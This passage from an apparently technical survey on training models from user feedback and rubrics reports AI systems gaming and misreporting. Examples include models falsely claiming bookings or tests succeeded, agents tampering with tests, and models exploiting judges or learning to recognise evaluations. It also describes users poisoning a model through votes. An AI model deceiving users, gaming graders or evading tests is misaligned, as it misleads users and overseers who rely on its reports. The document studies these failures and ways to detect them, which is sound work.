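Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far training on approval can change a model's behavior. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The training algorithm needed only these ratings, not pairs of answers to compare.

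In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, much as the coding agent claims that the tests passed. In other conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or theft when the user seemed to want encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too.

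The researchers also ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful advice while treating other users appropriately, so a developer looking at averages would have seen almost nothing wrong. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little or not at all.

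Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Filtering out false test reports might similarly lead an agent to persuade programmers that they don't need tests.

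The users in this study were language models told what to like, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would happen in a real product. However, the booking result could carry over to real users even if they aren't gullible, because they can't see the failed tool call.

### Deliberate attempts to steer the model

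Some users will give misleading feedback on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could change a model for everyone. The researchers made lasting changes that led models to accept invented facts, write less secure code and repeat false financial news.

Self-distillation doesn't remove this risk, since an attacker can write a misleading follow-up as easily as cast a vote. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from hostile feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt alongside the follow-up, but they didn't test this.

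A specialised topic is probably easier to attack than a popular one because fewer honest users react to answers about it. A developer can limit how much any one account contributes and require agreement from unrelated accounts before training on a new factual claim. Neither measure would stop an attacker with many accounts, so security-sensitive code and factual claims also need checks that don't depend on users' reactions.

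## How training against a rubric makes its scores misleading

A rubric lets the developer grade an agent without relying on users' reactions, but its scores become less trustworthy once the agent trains on them. The agent can learn to raise its score without getting better at what the developer wanted to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor's Composer did this with a reward based on users' behaviour, and models do it with rubrics too.

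The judge may give credit the rubric doesn't allow, or the rubric may omit something important. A better judge gives undue credit less often, but even a perfect one can't penalise a fault the rubric doesn't cover.

### Both faults in the date-bug rubric

If the coding agent trains on the five-criterion rubric for the date bug, it could raise its score by making the false report more convincing. It might describe the edit, name the test command, and add a "Verification" heading with the line "Tests run: all passed". The report deserves 3 out of 10 because the agent ran no tests, but if the judge accepts that line as evidence, it will award all 10.

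Training then rewards the false report. In a GRPO group with three other reports that score 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, the false report would have an advantage of about −1.3 if the judge scored it correctly. The judge's mistake raises it to +1, the same as the advantage of the honest report, which states that the tests haven't run, so training makes both reports more likely.

Agents already write this kind of report. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried to look up an artwork in an online list. The page returned only an introductory sentence, but the agent gave the artwork's position in the list and claimed to have verified everything. The record doesn't show whether this claim affected the grade.

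The agent can also get full marks when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the agent runs a single test that checks only whether the file loads, and truthfully reports that the test passed. It would score 10 out of 10 under the rubric as written, although nobody knows whether the date function works. All five criteria concern the report, and none covers whether the test was worth running.

### The exploitation rate

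Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades were not used in training, so if the training score rises but the panel's score doesn't, that suggests the judge is making errors.

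The exploitation rate is the share of newly gained credit that the panel rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues measured it every 25 training steps on 300 test questions. For criterion $k$ of question $i$, let $N_{ik}^{(t)}$ be 1 if the training judge gives credit at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_{ik}^{(t)}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that credit, and let $w_{ik}$ be the criterion's weight. Then

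$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)} J_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)}}.$$

If the judge starts crediting ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
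| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, almost two thirds of the newly gained credit was undeserved. The usual check before training, which compares the judge's grades with those of human experts, might not have warned the developer. On a separate set of expert-graded answers, the weak judge scored only four to six points lower than the strong one on macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally.

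A model can improve overall even when its exploitation rate is high. In the same run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The model's HealthBench score similarly rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The exploitation rate may also rise partly because a model makes fewer real improvements once the easier ones are done, so a steady number of wrong credits makes up a larger share of the new credits. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but the rate also rose by about 25 points with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

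### The errors that judges repeat

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36.0%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might give a coding agent full credit for running the tests even though it edited the code again afterward. In 34.6%, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if the answer had stated it. In the other 29.4%, it accepted something that was only on the same topic, such as a passing style check in place of a passing test. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both.

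A judge may give credit even when the required content is missing. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied it. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases, respectively. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore made some difference, but most answers could have earned credit without it.

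A judge can also give undeserved credit for presentation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise or a particular format. A small model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

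The model exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. A tidy summary of test results is probably such a feature, because agents that ran the tests have more reason to write one. But the pattern comes from only six runs, and a real judge's biases are likely to be weaker and less regular than a fixed bonus.

### When judges without the rubric prefer the untrained model

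Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by asking the panel of three models to compare the trained and untrained models with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

The ratings the panel gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers almost tripled in length. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead someone, and 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

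Some of the panel's preference comes from its instructions, which were to count false claims and to rank a short accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. On HealthBench questions, the panel chose the untrained model in only about 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. It describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, whose score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on similar criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. With a weighted sum, a model can make up the points it loses for omitting an emergency referral by adding easy, unrequested advice.

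The researchers then kept every criterion word for word but grouped them, so that a group earned points only if all its criteria held. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. The weighted sum is therefore part of the problem. But even the full method, which adds conditions that void a group's points, reached only 36.8, far below the untrained model. Points still add up across groups, and answers can still earn more of them by including extra material.

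The date-bug rubric has the same weakness, since an agent that hides two failed tests can still score 6 out of 10. Grouping the criteria about test results would remove most of that credit. It wouldn't change the score of the agent that runs a trivial test, because that agent meets every criterion.

### Remedies for judge errors

A stronger judge is the simplest remedy, though it costs more to run. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it also reduced the loss of overall quality, as rated by judges without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some of that loss therefore came from errors in applying the rubric. But the stronger judge still gave undeserved credit, and the omissions remained.

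The judge can also score evidence separately. In Fan and Yoon's method, the judge scores whether a criterion holds, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest score. A "Verification" heading would then add little to the score unless the trace contained a test run. The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary rubric training. But it also changed the rubrics during training, so the separate scores may account for only part of the gain.

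*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead of a judge to score criteria that have a definite answer. In its system, RLR³, a language model extracts a value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. For the coding agent, the value could be the number of tests it reports as passing. A judge still scores the other criteria.

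Yu and colleagues tested the grading on deliberately bad responses. Without the program, undeserved credit rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses that never gave a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses designed to fool the grader. Even with the program, a model in training could exploit the remaining errors. RLR³ also gives no reward if a response fails an essential criterion, so easy points can't make up for that failure. Training with RLR³ raised a vision-language model's average on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to 78.2, compared with 77.4 for the best version trained only on final answers.

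A program can check a number in the report but can't determine whether the test was sound. Agents can also exploit the tests. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that, in a review of coding sessions from training, the agent fitted its code too closely to the visible tests in 30.0% of sessions and tampered with tests in 3.7%. These sessions passed less often than average, so many of the attempts to exploit the tests probably failed. Agents that retrieved an existing solution passed more often (72.3%, compared with 60.0% overall). After the team filtered out faulty tasks and monitored the agents' actions, the share of tasks solved through such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

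### Knowing when to stop

Since the first part of training often helps, the developer could stop before the model gets worse. The training score won't show when to stop. A panel of strong judges would, but running it at every checkpoint is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric $C$ in the model's instructions and have it write answers $y$ to each question $x$. Then they compare how likely the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

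$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. Answers written with the rubric make a good target, because in medicine even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric. The model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without it.

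Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with a weak judge, at three model sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training score had a panel score about 0.005 to 0.018 below the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The checkpoint with the largest gap was at most about 0.001 below the best.

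The gap measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still improving at the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. An agent that had learned to run trivial tests would look equally successful by this measure.

### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step to slow reward hacking, and scores every answer in the group on the remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, while dropping 60% was worse than dropping none.

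They trained 8-billion-parameter models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on other benchmarks:

| Training method and subject | Best score from the stronger judge | Average score late in training | Credits the stronger judge rejected late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Half the criteria dropped, medicine | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
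| Full rubric, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Half the criteria dropped, science | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a model about 10 points better than the average late in training with criteria dropped. Dropping criteria is therefore most useful when the developer doesn't know when to stop. Most of these results come from single runs.

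Some criteria repeat each other in different words, so a trick can still work when only one of them is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together improved scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Neither method can make up for something the rubric leaves out, because every random selection comes from the same incomplete list.

### Adding criteria during training

OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), tries to fill in what the rubric leaves out. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It writes new criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover, and about eight remain after it removes duplicates. In one example, the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions that carbon dioxide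 turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks until a comparison produces a criterion against it.

Rezaei and colleagues also show why omissions distort training. Let $g_U$ be the average update to the weights under a complete rubric, $g_R$ the update under the written one, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \lVert w_I \rVert_1 \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\rVert^2}.$$

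The possible error is smaller when the criteria missing from the rubric carry less weight. This result assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly, so it covers only errors caused by missing criteria. The developer can't calculate the limit on that error without knowing what is missing.

The added criteria improved results over human-written rubrics alone, most on AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Corrected for answer length, that win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. The human-written rubrics had raised the uncorrected win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the corrected rate stayed at about 28%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed correct answers, the added criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1%.

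The method finds only omissions that show up as a difference between two answers. Its instructions forbid the language model from adding criteria from its own knowledge. If both versions of the coding agent run the same trivial test, comparing them won't reveal the omission. The judge can also misapply the new criteria, as it can the old ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts, which could complement these methods.

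### What new failures from deployment add

A failure in use can reveal an omission that every version of the model shares. Suppose a programmer merges the date fix and discovers two days later that it mishandles leap years. The trace shows that the agent ran only the test that loads the file. The developer can then add a criterion that the agent must run a test of the function it changed. The developer might never have thought of this criterion by comparing two reports during training, because the evidence came from using the code.

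The Qwen Team also points out that counterexamples reveal expectations people failed to state. The newest failures are especially useful, because an agent that has stopped claiming it ran tests that it never ran may have started running trivial ones instead. Developers can also find judge errors by having the judge grade new failures and looking at the ones it passes.

But if the date fix happens to work, nobody will complain about the trivial test. The developer should therefore also read some of the new version's highest-scoring sessions, because an agent that has learned to exploit the rubric will score well on it.

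## Deciding whether an update is better

A version that scores well on the rubric it trained on may still be worse than the one it would replace. Before releasing an update, the developer therefore compares the two versions on several sets of cases and then among real users:

| Check | What it can reveal about the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Cases the update was meant to fix | It still reports tests it never ran |
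| Held-out cases of the same failure | It improved only in the projects it trained on |
| Older cases | A failure that an earlier update fixed has come back |
| General and safety tests | It has got worse at database queries, or now writes malware on request |
| Release to a small share of users | Real sessions contain a problem that no test covers |

If a case was used for training, or somebody looked at it while rewriting the prompt, a pass on it proves little, because the update may have fixed only that case. A failure is more informative, because an agent that still fails on a case it was trained on is unlikely to do better on others.

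An agent that rewrites its own harness needs an automatic version of these checks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends accepting an edit only if the changed code ran during the test and results on held-out tasks didn't fall. It also recommends keeping the grading scripts in read-only storage so the agent can't alter them. *Harness-R1* (2026) instead rewards edits for their results on the tasks the failures came from, and suggests using held-out performance as a future improvement.

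### Keeping near-copies out of the held-out set

Suppose 15 of the developer's 40 false test reports come from one project whose test database is usually down. A random split would put some of the 15 in training and some in the held-out set. An agent that had learned to handle this one project would then appear to have improved in general. All traces from the same project or user should therefore go on the same side of the split. Training on older sessions and testing on newer ones also helps, since a released agent will face requests made after its training.

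The developer can also hold out a whole type of failure from training. If the training covers false test reports, the held-out set could include sessions in which an agent falsely claimed to have run a style checker or a database migration. Improvement on those sessions would suggest that the training reduced false claims beyond those about tests.

Filters that look for matching text miss most near-copies of benchmark problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for problems equivalent to benchmark problems but worded differently. All the standard filters together removed only 10.9% of the near-copies the researchers had confirmed for one programming benchmark and 0.6% for another.

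Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When the copies were as rare as in real training data, accuracy on the held-out problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, although the one paired with MuSR was so hard that the model scored near chance on it. The cases of the false test report probably resemble each other too, so a higher held-out score could mean the agent has learned what such cases look like. Adding some cases built another way, such as rebuilt projects alongside cut traces, helps detect this.

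Software can also leak test cases. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) discusses ALTK-Evolve, a system that learns from agents' traces. The system's score on 40 held-out retail tasks rose from 57.5 to 67.5. According to a bug report, since closed, its software for those tasks drew lessons from the test tasks by default. It isn't clear whether this affected the published score.

### Counting repaired and broken cases

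Suppose the old version passes 160 of 200 held-out cases (80%) and the new one passes 166 (83%). Because both ran on the same cases, the developer can compare them case by case. Say the update repaired 14 cases and broke 8, while the other 178 came out the same. If the update made no real difference, each of the 22 changed cases would be as likely to be a repair as a break. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction, is then

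$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{22}\binom{22}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.29.$$

Chance could easily explain the rise. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −1.6 to +7.6 points, so the update may also be a real improvement that the suite is too small to confirm. With the same rates of repair and breakage, the developer would need about 960 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the update had instead repaired six cases and broken none, the score would also have risen by 3 points, but $p$ would be 0.03.

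This calculation treats the cases as independent. If all 14 repairs come from the project with the missing database, they are closer to one repair than to 14, and the developer should count projects instead. The severity of the breaks also matters more than their number. One new case of deleting a user's files could outweigh 14 better reports, so the developer should decide before seeing the results which breaks would block a release.

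Some of the changes in results will be random. If an agent gives its usual result on each case 94% of the time, running the same version twice on 200 cases changes about 23 results. A rule against updates that break any case would therefore reject almost every update. A better approach is to run both versions several times on each case and compare the pass rates.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked four small models each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with the newer model reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of the questions reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, which users in those fields couldn't have known from the average. A single run of each Llama model missed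 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it showed were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be enough for these models, but long agent sessions may need more.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict which answers an update will break. They studied five updates to open models, all of which raised average accuracy. No signal worked everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the two models' probabilities more often helped with code and harder mathematics. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In two coding comparisons this caught about 30% of the broken answers, but only one showed a clear net gain (1.8 points), because the old model also got some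 requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

### Choosing among many versions

Developers usually test more than one candidate update. For example, Microsoft's Foundry platform has an optimizer in preview that uses production traces and evaluations to propose and rank changes to an agent (InfoQ, *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents*, 2026). If a developer tries many versions on one test suite and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will usually overstate how well it performs.

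Suppose 20 prompts would each pass 80% of cases in the long run. On a suite of 200 cases, their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will be about 85% on average, and with 200 prompts it will be about 88%, even though the prompts are equally good. In practice, the prompts are all tested on the same easy and hard cases, so their scores are correlated and the highest score is inflated less.

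Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a winning prompt's score is inflated when the same questions are used to choose and score it. They tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The winner scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. This gap probably overstates the inflation, because with their settings the reference is close to the average score of all the shortlisted prompts, and the winner may really be better than average. When they repeatedly chose the winner on some questions and scored it on others, the estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points below its original score. That difference is enough to change the decision when the old and new prompts have similar scores.

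The simplest remedy is to choose the winning update on one set of tasks and score it once on another. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* screened individual lessons for an agent that calls tools, and the only one that passed didn't replicate on held-out tasks. A neutral note also scored higher on those tasks than either set of lessons, so a new instruction should beat both a neutral one of similar length and no instruction.

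The second set also becomes less reliable with use, because each result the developer sees can influence the next change. A team can slow this by allowing only a few runs per release and reporting only totals. After several releases, it can move the used cases into training and replace them with new ones from recent traces. Cases collected after the candidate is final can't have influenced it. These cases should include ordinary sessions, since a set made only of the old version's failures favours the new version.

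### How much models forget

An update that fixes one failure can damage something unrelated. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 combinations of models and further training on 12 public benchmarks. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong, then subtracted the share that guessing would explain. If accuracy is $a$ before the training and $b$ after it, and each question has $k$ options, that share is

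$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b).$$

For example, a model that guesses on four-option questions both before and after an update will go from right to wrong on about 19% of them without forgetting anything. After correction for guessing, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics and logic often improved. Some of the losses may reflect the format of the answers more than missing knowledge, because a model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then go on to write code.

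How much a model forgot seemed to depend heavily on the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science and tool use. Reinforcement learning left its older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains but caused substantial forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models and attributed it to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates itself during training. A model that learns from its own answers tends to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this closeness on the new task with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to answers. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models.

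*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) showed that much of fine-tuning's apparent disadvantage came from the training settings. In one of the earlier tool-use experiments, a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older abilities. Fine-tuning then did about as well as an on-policy alternative on science and tool use. On bar exam questions, however, it produced a smaller gain (23.3 points compared with 26.7) and caused more forgetting (9.9 points compared with 5.4).

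The method therefore still affects how much a model forgets, but a developer can't tell the amount from the method alone. Joshi and colleagues add the change on the new task to the average change in older abilities, and choose the settings with the highest total. A developer could also set a limit on forgetting and choose the settings that improve the new task most within that limit. In Joshi and colleagues' work, three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices as all nine tests of older abilities. Most of the losses were in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, so a check that uses only multiple-choice questions could miss them.

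Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, recorded the best success rate that a model reached on each problem during training. The average rise to that best rate is the attained gain, and the average drop from it by the end is the unrecovered loss:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{attained gain} - \text{unrecovered loss}.$$

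For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the gain was 28.2 points and the loss was 17.5, for a net gain of 10.7 points. When the researchers mixed the model's earlier correct answers into the training, the net gain was 17.6 points (22.1 − 4.5). *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that replaying data from a model's initial training greatly reduces forgetting after fine-tuning. Random variation can inflate the best rate, but this raises the gain and the loss equally, so it cancels out of the net gain.

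Even a change to the prompt can break things that used to work. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested general-purpose additions to prompts on three sets of 30 cases. The results for Qwen 2.5 were:

| Prompt | Extracting data | Answering with citations | Following instructions | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Generic rules added | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
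| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |

The generic rules barely changed the total and the full prompt raised it considerably, but both made the model much worse at answering with citations. A developer who looked only at the total would have missed this. The test sets are small and partly generated from templates, and the citation test checks only for citation marks and expected words, but a fall from 26 to 9 is far too large to be chance. With Llama 3, the same generic rules raised the citation result from 19 to 22.

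### Releasing to a few users first

Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so the developer first gives the new version to a small random share of users and keeps the old one ready to restore. The developer should run the same search of the traces on both groups. Detecting rare failures takes a lot of traffic. If 0.1% of sessions contain a false test report and the update doubles that rate, the developer needs about 23,500 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even with a search that finds every case. A short trial can reveal crashes and other common problems, but it can't rule out rare ones.

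### When safety evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety evaluation results, which describe only the version tested, become outdated if a model keeps learning from its users. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less. It also learns how to exploit software flaws from security researchers, and may learn to recognise when it is being tested. Its safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so it has no special protection from these changes. After six months, the original evaluation no longer describes the assistant in use.

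According to the essay, this kind of learning is still some way off for the most advanced models, and developers generally release unchanging versions that they can test. But Cursor's cycle of about five hours already comes close. Automated tests fit into that time, but probing by experts takes weeks, so their findings may soon be out of date.

Running the same tests on every version shows whether the latest one still passes them. It doesn't reveal a dangerous ability that no test covers, and it is weak evidence about rare behaviour, since a model that gives no unsafe answers in 300 attempts could still give them about 1% of the time. According to the essay, a model may also learn from the tests themselves. The developer can keep test sessions out of the training data, but over many updates, releasing only the versions that pass still selects for models that are good at passing.

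Small losses can also add up. If each monthly update may lose 1 point on a safety test without blocking the release, the model could lose 12 points in a year even though each version looks acceptable next to the previous one. The developer should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older version. The essay proposes logging what the model learned and requiring a new evaluation when the model drifts beyond a set limit from the version that evaluators tested. It acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed. KL divergence could be one measure of drift, but Shenfeld and colleagues linked it to the loss of general abilities and didn't test whether it predicts a loss of safety.

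### Maintaining the suite

A suite that only grows becomes slow, and many of its cases stop showing differences between versions. Cacioli excluded 52% of the questions from the Llama comparison and 67% from the Qwen one because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. The developer can keep the cases that every version passes as regression tests and run them only before a release. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for the set that runs after every change.

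Near-copies are worth merging, because otherwise a single fault has far too much influence on the score. For example, the 15 traces from the project with the missing database could become two or three cases, with a note of how many sessions they represent.

Developers should remove a test case if the product no longer works the way the case assumes, or if its grading is wrong and nobody can repair it. Faulty grading is common. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* reports scoring defects in most of its held-out tool-calling tasks. But if developers look for defects only in the cases that the new version fails, they will remove mostly those cases, and the new version's score will rise even if it is no better. Reviewers should therefore also check some cases that it passes, preferably without knowing which ones it passed or failed. Cases of rare and serious failures, such as deleting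 a user's files, are worth keeping even after years of passes. Whenever the suite changes, developers need to run both versions on the new suite before comparing their scores.

A well-kept suite also helps the developer remove old fixes. Shah and Kathrotia warn that repeated patching fills an agent's instructions with contradictory rules. If the developer links each rule to the cases that prompted it, they can delete the rule, rerun those cases several times along with the rest of the suite, and restore the rule only if something breaks.

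## Whether repeated loops have improved models

A release check compares one version of a model with the next. It can't show whether a year of updates from the loop leaves the model better than it would have been without them, which is what a developer paying for the loop wants to know.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose the coding agent falsely reported passing tests in 5% of sessions in January and 1% in December. During the year, the developer trained it ten times on recorded failures, but also switched to a stronger base model, rewrote the harness and gained customers with simpler projects. Any of these could explain the drop.

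Good evidence would cover several cycles, because the first update may fix the easy failures and leave little for the next, and small errors in the training signal may take many updates to add up. It would also use a measure from outside the loop that the developer neither trains on nor revises. Finally, it would compare the loop with the same effort spent differently. For example, labelling 1,000 ordinary sessions might have helped just as much as labelling 1,000 failed ones.

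Companies seldom make that comparison, partly because they release many changes together. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), which describes using AI to improve a platform's search ranking, gives no online result for the final version because the platform's A/B test covered many changes at once.

Several gains from earlier sections also fall short of this standard. Cursor's published A/B test covers a single version of Composer. The 10-point gain in Trace2Eval came from second attempts at the same work, with no change to the weights. The 22 days of rule edits that Zha and colleagues describe raised accuracy on held-out cases by only 0.3 points.

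### Controlled experiments with many rounds

One of the clearest long comparisons, which predates the current chatbots, studied dynamic adversarial data collection. In this method, people write examples meant to fool a model, researchers retrain the model on them, and the next round targets the retrained model. Earlier studies, which stopped after one to three rounds, found that the method fixed some types of error but didn't necessarily help outside adversarial tests.

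In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran the method for 20 rounds on a task where a model decides whether a passage supports a statement. They built three equal-sized collections in parallel, including one of ordinary examples not written to fool a model, and tested the models trained on them on a fixed set written by experts. After four rounds, the ordinary examples produced the better model, but by the end the model trained on adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors.

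Stopping the experiment after four rounds would have led to the opposite conclusion, so a disappointing first few months doesn't prove that a loop is useless. But the annotators in this experiment were looking for new weaknesses. Users keep running into the same few failures, so recorded failures may be much less varied than the annotators' examples.

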